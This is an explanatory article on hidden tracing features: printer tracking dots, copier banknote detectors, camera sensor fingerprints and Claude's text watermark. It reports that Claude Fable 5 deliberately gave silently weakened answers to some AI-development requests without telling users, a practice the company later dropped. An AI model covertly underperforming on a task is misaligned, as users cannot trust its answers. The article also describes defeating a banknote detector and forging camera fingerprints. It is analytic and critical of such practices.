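# Hidden tracing features required in consumer technology, and what they imply for AI models

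## What counts as a hidden tracing feature

A hidden tracing feature is a function of an ordinary product that lets someone trace its output to a device, company or person, and that the user does not notice in normal use. People often stretch the idea to cover other things a product may do without its user's knowledge, such as giving police access to messages or deliberately underperforming on a task.

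Colour laser printers are the standard example. In October 2005, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, decoded the pattern of tiny yellow dots that Xerox DocuColor printers print over each page (United Press International, 2005). According to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*, the dots give the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. A paragraph written by a recent version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, also contains a hidden statistical pattern in its word choices, which anyone with the right secret key can detect. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the pattern can be used to estimate how likely it is that Claude took part in writing the text, but it contains no information about the user, the user's organisation or the chat.

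Readers can't see either mark, but the two differ in most other ways, and calling both "secret watermarks" misdescribes at least one of them. The dots identify one machine in one office, while the watermark identifies a model that many people use at once. Printer makers added the dots under a deal with the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeit money, and kept quiet about it. Anthropic added the watermark to comply with a published European law and announced it.

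### Marking, access, refusal and silent weakening

Arguments about such features tend to conflate four things. One is marking output, where the product adds information to whatever it makes, as the printer and the watermark do.

Giving outsiders access is different from hidden tracing. The Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s, scrambled telephone calls while the government kept the means to unscramble them. A call on such a phone sounds like any other call and carries no mark that a suspicious user could examine.

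Refusing certain tasks is the most open of the four, since the user at least knows that the work did not get done, even if the reason is unclear. A user can't tell when a product secretly changes how well it does a task. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes both kinds of restriction in a single product. When users of Claude Fable 5 asked for certain help with cybersecurity or biology, the system passed them to a less powerful model and displayed a notice. When they asked for help with cutting-edge AI development, it gave them a deliberately weakened answer without a notice. This second kind of restriction is a silent limit. Anthropic dropped it the day after the model's release, and by June 11, 2026, the company was promising to tell users about both rejected and downgraded requests, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI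 will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The four should be distinguished because they harm people in different ways. A mark can remove people's anonymity, and outside access can breach their confidentiality. A refusal leaves their task undone. A silent limit leaves them unable to rely on the answer, because someone who receives poor advice cannot tell whether the model was limited.

One product can combine several kinds of feature. In *Information Hiding*, Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1999) described a proposal for commercial films to carry a hidden "never copy" mark and for DVD players to block copying when they detected it. A person might reasonably accept the mark but object to the block on copying.

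### How the techniques work

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. Herodotus tells of Histiaeus, who tattooed a message on a slave's shaved head and let the hair grow back. Encryption instead scrambles a message so that outsiders can see that it exists but cannot read it. A key, in practice a long number, controls the scrambling, so people can share the procedure and keep only the key secret. Some systems use a pair of keys, where the owner signs a file with the private key and anybody can check the signature with the public one.

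Hidden marks can use keys too. Petitcolas and colleagues write the embedding of a mark as a mapping

I × K × M → Ĩ

where I is the original item, K the key, M the mark and Ĩ the marked item. Detection starts from Ĩ′, the item as the detector finds it, perhaps after copying or editing. In one type of system the detector recovers the mark itself (Ĩ′ × K → M). In another it already holds the mark and only answers yes or no to whether the item contains it (Ĩ′ × K × M → {0, 1}).

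The distinction that matters most for privacy is between presence marks and identity marks. A presence mark shows only that a given system was involved, while an identity mark also carries a number that can point to a device, an account or a person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls a mark that encodes only its own presence a "zero-bit watermark", and its *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) found that most proposed methods for text were of this kind. An identity mark needs room for more data. According to EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, each copy of the Xerox dot grid holds about ten useful bytes of seven bits, or some 70 bits, and the printer repeats the grid across the whole page. Text offers far less space, and packing more information into it either distorts the text more or makes the mark easier to destroy by editing. NIST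 noted early research on text marks that carry more than their presence, so this limit may not be permanent.

A mark without an identifier does not guarantee anonymity either. A company that stores its model's outputs can compare a text with its records, and if those records are linked to account details, it may identify the user even when the text has no mark.

A digital watermark is a pattern embedded in the content itself, such as in the pixels of a picture or the words of a paragraph. Metadata is information stored alongside the content, in separate fields of the file. Content Credentials, an industry standard also called C2PA, put a signed note about a file's origin in its metadata, where any compatible tool can read it. A screenshot of the content does not include the note. Plain text in a chat window has no metadata fields, so the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency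 of AI-Generated Content* (2026) accepts a watermark alone for it.

The word "fingerprint" is ambiguous here. Petitcolas and colleagues used it for a hidden serial number that shows which customer leaked a copy. In the Commission's code, it means a compact description computed from the content and used to look it up later, with nothing added to the content. Camera specialists use it for the pattern that slight differences between a sensor's pixels leave in every photograph. That pattern is an identifying feature even though no manufacturer put it there on purpose.

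A language model writes one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every candidate token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The sea was" and the model gives "calm" a probability of 0.6 and "still" 0.4. The software picks a random number between 0 and 1, writes "calm" if the number is below 0.6, and otherwise writes "still". Claude's watermark changes only the source of the random number, which the software computes from the secret key and the preceding few words. Someone with the key can later repeat the computation along the whole passage and check whether the choices match more often than chance would explain. The software can't mark a token when the model has no real choice, as after "2 + 2 =".

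Companies also steer models through the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user usually does not see. A system prompt is ordinary text, so a company can publish it. Willison (2026) noted in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic publishes the prompts for its consumer apps, including past versions, but not those for its tools Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Sometimes outsiders can only infer that a prompt exists. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's programming interface, and it answered correctly. A model cannot learn today's date from its training, so something had supplied it.

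### Four questions to ask of any feature

With these terms, we can ask the same questions about a printer, a telephone or an AI model. Who required the feature, and did they do so by law, order or request? What does it reveal or change? What does the company tell the user, and when? Who can read or use it?

The first separates a company's own choice from a third-party mandate, which is a requirement imposed by someone other than the maker or the user, usually a government. Mandates vary in how far the public can examine them. Anyone can read Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, a law that obliges providers to mark AI-generated output in a form that machines can detect. The Commission's code of practice fills in the methods, and signing it is voluntary, according to the Commission's press release, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). An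 order binds a particular company, and some laws forbid the company to reveal that it has received one. An informal request may leave no public text. The printer deal was an informal request, and an EFF lawyer, Lee Tien, asked at the time what other deals might exist. By contrast, Goldman's report presents the silent limit in Fable 5 as Anthropic's own policy.

The main question about what a feature reveals is whether it reveals only presence or also identity. For features that change the product's work, scale also matters, though a small scale can be less reassuring than it seems. Anthropic estimated that its silent limit would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, but a user who got a disappointing answer couldn't tell whether the limit had affected it.

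Disclosure is usually a matter of degree. Strictly, a feature is undisclosed only if nobody has told users about it. By that standard the silent limit was disclosed, because Anthropic described it in a paragraph of the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, but it was invisible in use. Claude's watermark is invisible in use too. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg pointed out in *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text* that the watermark has no visible label and can't be switched off, and that Anthropic disclosed it by updating its help pages. But timing seems to matter much less for the watermark. A programmer about to build on a weakened answer needs the warning at that moment, while a writer who learned of the watermark last month has lost little by seeing no reminder today.

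NIST calls a watermark public if everything needed to detect it is openly available, and private if only a privileged group can detect it. The European Commission's code falls between the two. Signatories should offer the general public free detection wherever people may come across the content, but may restrict detectors for plain text, which are less reliable, to verified users such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes this split as of December 2026. Anyone can use the company's file checker, but its text detector is still in private preview for eligible organisations.

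### Hiding the feature and hiding the key

A company or government can hide that a tracing feature exists, or it can announce the feature and hide only the key or another technical detail needed to read, forge or remove a mark.

Legal theorists make a similar distinction between shallow and deep secrets. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) takes it from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who drew it in 1988. A secret is shallow when the people it affects know that someone is withholding something from them, and deep when they have no idea that there is anything to know. Scheppele thought deep secrets presumptively unjust because someone who knows of a shallow secret can decide whether to investigate, but someone who suspects nothing can't guard against a deep one, however careful they are. Her reasoning carries over easily to products. A printer owner who has heard about the dots can write the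 leaflet by hand or complain to a legislator without knowing how to decode the dots.

Pozen measures how deep a secret is by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. Knowledge of the printer dots was already uneven before EFF decoded them. Xerox had admitted providing the dots to the government, so anyone who followed such matters knew there was something to decode, while ordinary printer owners presumably knew nothing.

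One argument for hiding a feature's existence is that counterfeiters who know about the dots can use another machine, so the dots would catch fewer of them. A deep secret isn't necessarily kept in bad faith either, as Pozen's example of a surprise birthday party shows. But anyone who makes this argument has to justify keeping every honest user ignorant to catch a few dishonest ones. Hiding a key is much easier to justify. NIST warned that if a watermark's key became public, anyone could potentially apply the mark, and so attribute a text to a model that didn't write it.

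Cryptographers reached a similar view for practical reasons. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers to assume that the opponent knows the method, so that security rests on the key alone. Petitcolas and colleagues extended this advice to hidden messages. In a secure system, they wrote, an opponent who understands the method but lacks the key finds no evidence of a message. They concluded that designers should publish any such method intended for wide use. Claude's watermark roughly follows this pattern. Everyone may know that it exists, and the method it adapts is published, but a reader without the key cannot tell whether a particular paragraph carries the mark. The Xerox code had no key and was protected only as long as nobody worked out its layout. Xerox had indicated that only the Secret Service could read the dots, but a handful of researchers decoded them by comparing test pages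 that supporters had sent in.

Because the key is hidden, users cannot read the watermark to confirm directly that it holds no identifier. For now, they have to trust Anthropic on this unless an independent auditor gets access to the key and the marking software.

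## Tracking dots in colour printers

Most colour laser printers and copiers, not only Xerox's, add a pattern of yellow dots to their pages. ScienceBlogs' *News about the yellow dots on laser printouts* reports that each dot is about a tenth of a millimetre across, neighbouring dots are about a millimetre apart, and a sheet of A4 holds about 150 copies of the pattern. With this many copies, a torn scrap or a page mostly covered with text can still contain a complete one. The dots are hard to see on white paper, but yellow toner absorbs blue light, so they look black under a blue lamp. EFF found that most people with good eyesight could see them with a blue light or a magnifying glass.

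### Decoding a page

On Xerox's DocuColor machines the dots form a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows. The top row and the leftmost column serve only to catch reading errors. The other seven rows stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, from top to bottom. A column's value is the sum of the values of the rows where it has dots. It can be any number from 0 to 127, which is enough for two decimal digits.

Suppose that a printer with the serial number 00654321 prints a page at 14:37 on 19 June 2005. The decoding program that EFF (2005) published would read the grid like this:

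| Column | Meaning | Value | Rows with dots | Dot in top row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Minute | 37 | 32, 4, 1 | No |
| 5 | Hour | 14 | 8, 4, 2 | No |
| 6 | Day | 19 | 16, 2, 1 | No |
| 7 | Month | 6 | 4, 2 | Yes |
| 8 | Year | 5 | 4, 1 | Yes |
| 11 | Serial number, last two digits | 21 | 16, 4, 1 | No |
| 12 | Serial number | 43 | 32, 8, 2, 1 | Yes |
| 13 | Serial number | 65 | 64, 1 | Yes |
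| 14 | Serial number, first two digits | 0 | None | Yes |

The serial number runs from right to left, so columns 14, 13, 12 and 11 give 00, 65, 43 and 21. Some machines have six-digit serial numbers and may not use column 14. The year has two digits, so EFF's programmers guessed that 70 to 99 meant the 1900s and anything else the 2000s. Their program skips columns 3, 4, 9 and 10, and displays the value of column 15 without interpreting it.

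The top row is a parity check. The printer adds a dot there whenever a column would otherwise have an even number of dots. June is 4 + 2, so the month column has two dots and gets a third at the top. The minute column already has three, so it gets none. The leftmost column is the parity check for the seven rows below the top one.

Suppose a smudge hides the dot for 4 in the minute column. The time would come out as 14:33, but the minute column and the row for 4 would each have an even number of dots. The error has to be where they cross, so the program fills in the missing dot. If the check fails in more than one row or column, the program warns that it could not correct the errors.

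The grid includes a serial number but no person's name. To find the buyer, police have to ask the manufacturer or distributor to look up the number in its sales records, as EFF (2005) explained in a request for government records. Those records may not be precise enough to identify the buyer. When Dutch railway police were looking for a printer used to forge tickets, the distributor could identify only its batch, so the police got sales details for about 100 machines, according to Canton (2008), in *Tracking counterfeits through laser printers*. Even an exact match identifies only the printer, which a whole office may share.

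Other manufacturers use other codes. For *Revealing Traces in printouts and scans* (2022), the group dys2p examined pages from its own Canon machine and found 18 dots in a slanted pattern that probably encodes the serial number. The pattern stayed the same whatever the date, time or content of the page, so the Canon code seems to reveal less than the Xerox one. The machine marked colour prints and copies, but pages printed only in black had no visible dots.

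A page with only black text can still carry tracking dots. dys2p also checked 200 documents it had received from 200 different companies, associations and public offices, and found dots on some that were in black and white. Automatic colour selection is a likely reason, since in dys2p's own tests the Canon machine also added dots when left to choose between colour and black.

### From counterfeiting fears to a quiet arrangement

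*Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (Richter, Escher and colleagues, 2018) points out that most methods of tracing a printout without a deliberate mark identify the model of printer and not the individual machine. The FBI ran into this limit in 1971, after activists raided one of its offices in Pennsylvania and sent copies of its files to newspapers. According to Anzuoni's *Tracing Paper*, Xerox helped the FBI work out that the copies came from a Xerox 660 and handed over a list of customers who leased that model, but then refused to go further. The FBI put more than 200 agents on the case and never prosecuted anyone for the raid. If each copy had carried a serial number, the search could have started with one machine.

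Tracking dots arose from governments' fear that people would forge money with colour copiers, which were becoming better and more common by the 1980s. According to Anzuoni, Japan was the first country to require traceable codes, and Fuji-Xerox, a Japanese-American joint venture, developed the yellow dots in the mid-1980s. The United States passed no such law, but industry insiders reported that officials had let manufacturers know that machines without traceable marks could be hard to sell there. Canton likewise wrote that the companies developed the technology because countries were reluctant to allow sales without it. Both accounts are second-hand, and the government's own papers are less explicit about the pressure.

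EFF asked ten US agencies for records about the dots. In December 2008 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, the part of the Treasury that prints banknotes, released papers to EFF. They include a letter to Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, from Armand (1995), who chaired the steering committee of a study group that central banks had set up with banknote printers. An attached summary describes a tracing system, already in operation, that let police trace a forged note to the specific copier that made it. The Japan Business Machine Makers Association, whose members made all the world's colour copiers at the time, had developed the system "voluntarily".

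The manufacturers' cooperation may not have been entirely voluntary. In the same summary, Armand's committee suggested that legislation might one day be necessary to keep out copiers and scanners without adequate protection against counterfeiting. The industry depended on exports, so it had good reason to cooperate before that happened. However, the summary contains no record of anyone threatening the manufacturers with such legislation.

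Two years later, the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (1997) sent the Secret Service the Japanese association's draft rules for distributing its decoding software to other countries. After checking the applicant's identity, the association would send a floppy disk to the central bank or national police headquarters of any country that applied and paid 500,000 yen. One official in each country would have to promise to control further copies. The budget assumed that 30 countries would eventually join. According to the history *Tracking dots in printers*, which draws mainly on government papers, some 23 countries were receiving the disks by 1998. The software apparently identified only the manufacturer, whose designated contact person then traced the machine.

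The cooperation seems to have worked, though perhaps not smoothly. Stone (1998) reported in *Agenda/Summary for Plenary Meeting* that police forces around the world had used the system to solve crimes or convict counterfeiters. That same month, according to draft minutes from the Bank for International Settlements (1998), the study group reminded its delegates to report quickly any copier maker that was slow to provide information.

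These papers show that central banks, police and an industry association jointly maintained a system for tracing colour copies without a public statute to authorise it. The letters and minutes refer to a "tracing system" and to "bitmap" software but never mention yellow dots. That these terms refer to the dots is an inference, though a strong one, because the purpose, the period and the companies all match.

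It is harder to say who agreed to what. Stone recorded a signed memorandum between the central banks and the Japanese association on detecting banknotes, but no equivalent for tracing. In 2015 EFF added a warning to its *List printers which do or do not display tracking dots*, saying that the papers "suggested" a secret agreement covering all the major manufacturers of colour laser printers, but that it still did not know whether this was correct. Two years later it stated as fact that the dots resulted from secret agreements between governments and the industry. The more cautious 2015 wording fits the evidence better.

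The blog post *At CNN, "U.S. offers download of new $50 bill"* (2004) quotes a 1998 US government solicitation, which the Associated Press had obtained, as demanding a tracing system in "any color printer". The marks were to serve as a backup if somebody got past the machine's banknote detector. A solicitation normally sets terms for companies that bid for a contract, so this one does not show that the whole industry had to include tracing.

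### How the secret came out

The dots became widely known in the autumn of 2004. In October the magazine PC World reported on the Dutch ticket investigation. In November it reported that several companies were quietly encoding serial numbers on every page their colour laser printers and copiers produced. EFF decoded the Xerox grid a year later.

A determined customer could have found some information about the dots from manufacturers, but buyers were given no plain notice in a place where they might read it. EFF found a German product sheet for the Xerox DocuColor 5252 which stated that each copy carried a mark, invisible under normal conditions, that could identify the machine. The sheet attributed the feature to the "Forderung" of numerous governments, which EFF translated as their "standards", though the word ordinarily means "demand". Toshiba also confirmed the dots for a number of its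 models, and dys2p traces the basic technique to public patents, including one that Xerox applied for in 1993. ScienceBlogs's claim that no manufacturer has ever published anything about the dots is therefore slightly overstated.

EFF's list of tested printers shows how widespread tracking dots had become. Volunteers sent in pages from about a dozen countries, and EFF found dots on models from Brother, Canon, Dell, Epson, Hewlett-Packard, Konica Minolta, Kyocera, Lexmark, Ricoh and Xerox, among others. It saw none on the Oki and Samsung models it tested, but it cautioned that a "no" on the list meant only that it could not see yellow dots. According to EFF, some of the documents it obtained pointed to a newer method that apparently slightly shifts dots the printer would have printed anyway, so looking for stray yellow dots would not reveal it.

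In 2018 Richter and colleagues at the Technical University of Dresden published the broadest study of the codes. They collected 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers, according to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018), and built a program that automatically extracts and decodes the dots. They found a previously undescribed pattern and concluded that nearly all modern colour laser printers print tracking dots. Their program can also make prints anonymous by scrambling the pattern, but it does not recognise every code. When Anzuoni tried it on pages from two Xerox machines, it found nothing, although ultraviolet light had shown dots on one of them.

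The companies still said little about the dots after their existence became public. Most of those that the Dresden researchers contacted declined to comment. One referred them to the German central bank and to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, a body of central banks that works against forgery, but neither could help. In 2019, when the dots had been public knowledge for 15 years, a German data protection authority asked Canon about them. According to dys2p, Canon cited cooperation between police and the printing industry, initiated by Europol and Interpol, and a voluntary commitment by manufacturers. It said that a confidentiality agreement prevented it from giving details.

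### Machines that refuse banknotes

Many copiers and some image editors also will not process pictures of money. This feature has the same purpose as the dots, and the same central banks promoted it, but it works by blocking a task rather than by identifying anyone.

Armand's study group wanted copiers to recognise a common mark printed on banknotes and then stop copying. The Japanese company Omron developed the detector. The group acknowledged that people might get around it if the mark's function became known, so it also wanted special fibres in the paper that copiers could detect with microwaves. The manufacturers had no experience with microwave technology and resisted, and only the common mark went ahead. Stone reported that by June 1998 all the major copier makers were installing detectors in production lines begun after 1 January 1997.

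The computer scientist Markus Kuhn discovered such a mark on euro notes through his own experiments and published it in 2002, calling it the EURion constellation. Twenty years later, dys2p tested euro notes from 5 to 50 euros on its Canon machine, which left parts of the image blank or spoiled it with black areas and streaks. When the testers covered part of the constellation, the machine copied the rest of the note normally. Publicity had made the detector easy to defeat, as the central banks feared, but it could still stop someone who put a note on the glass without knowing the trick, the sort of "casual" counterfeiter the study group had hoped to deter. This suggests that a safeguard can keep some of its value after people learn about it, which matters for the publicity principle, the view that a rule is legitimate only if it could be publicly stated and defended.

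The central banks later extended the idea to personal computers. They commissioned Digimarc, an American watermarking company, to adapt its technology, and offered the resulting software to the industry for free. The software first appeared in Adobe's image editor Photoshop CS in late 2003. GCN (2004) reported that the Federal Reserve would not say how many companies were using the code, citing confidentiality agreements.

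Photoshop users soon noticed. In *Cat's out of the bag*, dated 7 January 2004, Adobe employee Connor (2004) told a central bank contact that the online outcry had begun, a little later than he expected. Soon afterwards Adobe (2004) asked whether it could make a public statement about the central banks' efforts, because the dispute threatened its sales and brand. Adobe was also unsure whether Digimarc should answer a question about which images the software ought to block. Adobe had put a component into its product that it did not feel free to explain to customers and perhaps did not fully control.

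In their own announcement that March, quoted by dys2p, the central banks said that companies had adopted the system voluntarily, that it could not track the use of a computer and that consumers would notice no difference in how well products worked. The Photoshop complaints showed that the last claim was too optimistic. Nothing in the tests or the released papers contradicts the claim about tracking, but it covers only the banknote software. A Federal Reserve spokesman made this distinction in 2005, telling reporters that the software was aimed mostly at personal computers and inkjet printers, not at machines like the DocuColor, according to Fox News' *Secret tracking codes found in laser printers*. A customer who read only the banks' announcement could easily have concluded that no anti-counterfeiting feature tracked anyone.

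### Uses beyond forged money

The official defence was that the dots had a narrow purpose and that, according to Xerox, only the Secret Service could read them. A Secret Service spokesman called them "strictly a countermeasure" against counterfeiting, TribLive's *Group cracks color printer tracking code* reported. On this view, honest users lose nothing because nobody looks at the dots on an ordinary letter.

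Xerox's claim about who could read the code is doubtful. The Secret Service had received the draft rules of 1997, so it knew of plans to give decoding software to police and central banks in many countries. Xerox may have meant only its own DocuColor code, which that software may not have covered. Even so, the claim stopped being true once EFF decoded the grid. AI companies now limit access to their text watermark detectors, and those limits would fail in the same way if a key leaked.

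EFF's main objection, in *Is Your Printer Spying On You?*, was that no law stopped the Secret Service from tracing documents other than money, or limited what other agencies could ask manufacturers to identify. EFF also knew of no law on passing the results to foreign governments. It worried most about dissidents, who print leaflets because paper seems anonymous, and pointed out that the FBI had collected more than 1,100 pages on the American Civil Liberties Union since 2001. Franco Frattini, the EU's justice commissioner, accepted part of the argument. Canton quotes him as saying that using the marks may violate the right to privacy where they can identify individuals.

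There is some evidence that the purpose widened, as EFF said it could. The Dutch investigation already concerned forged railway tickets rather than money. By 2007 Europol was handling more tracing requests about documents than about forged euros, according to *Tracking dots in printers*, although many of those documents may have been forged identity papers. Other cases did not involve forgery. dys2p reports that the dots led to the identification of staff in Berlin's state security police who had sent 42 people threatening letters containing internal police information. ScienceBlogs also mentions an arsonist in Berlin and a militant Islamist, but says only that the code "presumably" helped to convict them.

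Many people would approve of catching an arsonist this way, but the cases show that the Secret Service's assurance, even if true, described one agency's policy and could not bind police in Berlin. There is much less evidence for EFF's fear about dissidents. In 2005 EFF offered no example of a government tracing a pamphleteer through the dots, and no such case has come to light since. This is only mildly reassuring, because police have little reason to reveal a tracing method when other evidence will do.

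The best-known supposed example is Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) whom the FBI arrested in June 2017 for leaking a classified report to the news site The Intercept. The Intercept had sent the NSA scans of the pages to verify them, and the scan it published contained dots from a Xerox DocuColor. TU Dresden wrote that the dots had "reportedly" identified her, and dys2p states this as fact. But the FBI's sworn affidavit supporting her arrest described how the government had found her and did not mention the dots. EFF pointed this out within days and concluded that the dots may have played no role. An employer that logs print jobs or knows who opened a file can often find a leaker without the dots.

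No public evidence shows that the dots led the FBI to Winner, though they may have confirmed what investigators already knew. The security researcher Rob Graham used EFF's tool to decode them from the scan The Intercept published, so any reader could have found the date the document was printed.

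## Camera sensor fingerprints

The fingerprint that a camera sensor leaves in every photograph is an accident of manufacturing, unlike printer dots. A sensor is a grid of millions of light detectors, and small flaws make each one slightly too sensitive or not sensitive enough. These errors stay the same from one picture to the next. Specialists call the pattern photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. According to *Photo Response Non-Uniformity Extraction and Detection*, it differs even between cameras of the same model.

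Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan (2006), in *Digital camera identification from sensor pattern noise*, used this noise to test which camera took a picture, and estimated the test's error rates on about 320 images from nine cameras. In *Digital Cameras Have Unique Fingerprints* (2006), the security writer Bruce Schneier repeated a report that Fridrich's laboratory had matched 2,700 pictures to nine cameras without a mistake, and guessed that forging the fingerprint would be relatively easy.

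### From pixels to a match

The standard model of a photograph is

image = true scene + true scene × K + other noise

where K is the fingerprint, one small number for each pixel. A pixel with a K of 0.01 records 1% too much light. Because K multiplies the scene, the error is larger in bright areas and vanishes in a completely black one.

To estimate K, an analyst collects photographs from the camera, usually 20 or more. A program makes a smoothed copy of each one, and the analyst subtracts the copy from the original. The remainder, called the residual, contains the fingerprint mixed with random noise and with bits of the scene that the smoothing missed. Random noise changes from picture to picture and tends to cancel out over many of them, while the fingerprint does not. The usual estimate for a pixel is

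K̂ = Σ(W × I) / Σ(I²)

where I is the pixel's brightness in a photograph, W is its residual, and the sums run over all the photographs. Bright photographs count for more, since the fingerprint is stronger in them.

Suppose a pixel's true K is 0.01 and its brightness in three photographs is 200, 100 and 150. The fingerprint alone would leave residuals of 2, 1 and 1.5, but random noise changes them to 3, 0 and 1. The top sum is then 600 + 0 + 150 = 750 and the bottom sum is 72,500, so the estimate is about 0.0103. Real estimates for single pixels are much rougher, but the test compares millions of pixels at once. Analysts also subtract the average of each row and column to reduce patterns that come from the circuits and colour processing rather than from the individual sensor.

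With a disputed photograph, the analyst extracts the residual in the same way. Multiplying K̂ by the photograph's brightness predicts the trace that the suspected camera would have left, and the analyst measures how closely the residual and the prediction correlate. For a baseline, the analyst slides the prediction to other positions, where it should not fit, and calculates the peak-to-correlation energy:

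PCE = (correlation at the best position)² / average of (correlation at other positions)²

If another camera took the photograph, no position should stand out much. Researchers commonly declare a match when the PCE is above 60, meaning the best correlation is nearly eight times as strong as a typical one elsewhere.

Much of the support for that threshold comes from *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009), which tested over a million images from 6,896 cameras. The test recognised the right camera 97.6% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000, according to *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río, 2025). This is an excellent result for checking one suspect's camera, but searching a large database is riskier. At that false-alarm rate, comparing one photograph with a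 million stored fingerprints would produce about ten false matches.

Schneier was right to worry about forgery. In *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, Goljan, Fridrich and Chen considered an attacker who estimates a camera's fingerprint from its pictures and adds it to a picture from a different camera, which could frame the first camera's owner. They also developed ways to detect this, including the triangle test. An estimated fingerprint retains traces of the pictures used to make it, so the owner can compare the forgery with pictures the attacker may have used. Fernández-Menduiña and Pérez-González (2022) showed that these traces are also a privacy risk, because anyone who stores a camera's fingerprint also stores some information about the pictures used to make it.

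### When phones share a fingerprint

The early tests used cameras that altered their pictures far less than modern phones, which may merge several exposures, remove noise and blur the background before saving a picture. Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, checked whether the method still worked. They downloaded more than 33,000 images from Flickr, covering 45 phone models and 25 other camera models, and compared each person's photographs with the fingerprints of other people's devices of the same model.

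At the usual threshold of 60, the false-match rate was 8.5% for the iPhone 11 Pro, 18.1% for the Samsung Galaxy S10 at 12 megapixels and 28.6% for the Huawei P20 Pro, although the P20 Pro figure comes from only two phones. Other phones, including the iPhone 8 Plus and the Galaxy S9, produced no false matches. Two Flickr accounts might conceivably have shared one phone, but in the cases checked, location tags placed the falsely matched phones far apart. One badly affected camera, the Fujifilm X-T30, writes its serial number into its files, which confirmed that the matched pictures came from different cameras. Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem, because false matches often scored well above the typical correct match.

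These errors matter in criminal investigations and trials. Iuliani and colleagues cited *United States v. Railey*, a 2011 federal case in Alabama, as an example of the method's use in evidence, and noted that police use it to investigate crimes such as child sexual exploitation. The warning came partly from within the industry, since Fontani worked for Amped Software, which sells a program for this kind of analysis.

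Later research explained some of the false matches. When an iPhone blurs the background in portrait mode, it adds an artificial noise pattern to the blurred area, and different iPhones add similar patterns. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez found that ignoring the blurred areas greatly reduced false matches (*Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern*, 2025). They also used the pattern to trace portraits across iPhone models and iOS versions. The pattern can therefore help identify the kind of phone that took a photo, but not the individual phone.

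Vázquez-Padín and colleagues found a diagonal pattern in pictures from Samsung's Galaxy S9 and S10 phones sold outside the United States. The pattern is stronger than the sensor's own fingerprint, and its exact origin is unclear. The newer S models they checked seem largely free of it, but the mid-range Galaxy A56, released in 2025, still has such a pattern. On their own S10, they took the reference pictures in raw format, which bypasses the phone's processing. This removed the false matches the pattern had caused, and the test still recognised 94% of the phone's ordinary photographs. An investigator needs the phone in hand to do this, and the affected A-series phones do not offer raw pictures.

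The newest results are more hopeful. *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (Loison, Bammey and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 recent phones from Apple, Google and Samsung. For one group of iPhone 17 Pro Max phones, keeping false matches down to 5% required a threshold of 1,527 instead of 60, and the test then found only 11.2% of the true matches. The paper's remedy is to compare the photograph with other phones of the same model and software version, and to subtract the average of those scores from the suspect phone's score. For example, if a photograph scores 1,400 against the suspect's phone and an average of 1,300 against three others, it falls short of 1,527, but the difference of 100 is above the new threshold, which was 59 for this group.

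This raised the share of true matches found from 11.2% to 93.8%. The gains were smaller on other phones, such as the Pixel 10 Pro, where the share rose from 50.8% to 60%. Each phone's own fingerprint evidently survives the processing, but on the iPhones the shared pattern had mostly masked it. The method isn't ready for casework, as Loison and colleagues acknowledged. No group had more than six phones, a 5% false-match rate is too high for forensic use, and the calculation assumes that the phone that took the picture is among the candidates. For now, a score just above 60 on a recent phone is weak evidence unless the analyst has tested other phones of the same model.

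### What a disclosure rule would miss

A sensor fingerprint can expose someone more easily than printer dots can. Tracing the dots to a buyer requires sales records, but linking a photograph to a person may require only other photographs from the same camera, which many people post under their own names. People can do this without the state's help, because Binghamton University's *Camera Fingerprint* page offers the software for download. Someone who uses the same camera for an anonymous account and a named one could in principle reveal the connection unintentionally. Removing a photograph's metadata, including any Content Credentials, does not remove the fingerprint.

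Users cannot consent to a feature that they cannot see and the maker never mentions. A law that made companies disclose only the tracing features that governments had required would cover printer dots but not sensor fingerprints. A better rule would make companies disclose any tracing their products allow, whether or not a government required it.

A duty to warn people about identifying features would be manageable if it covered only features that the manufacturer knows about or that are well established in public research. A manufacturer can't warn people about a quirk that nobody has discovered. That would have excused a camera maker in 2000, but it is a poor excuse now that the method has been public for two decades. The duty could also protect people from false accusations. Samsung is better placed than outside researchers to explain the diagonal pattern, and an early notice about it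 could have warned investigators not to trust matches between those phones.

### Writing style as a fingerprint

AI models have a rough equivalent of the sensor fingerprint, which can also arise without anyone intending it. Even without a watermark, a model's habits of phrasing and punctuation can show which company made it. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2025) reports a classifier that told the outputs of five chat models apart with 97.1% accuracy.

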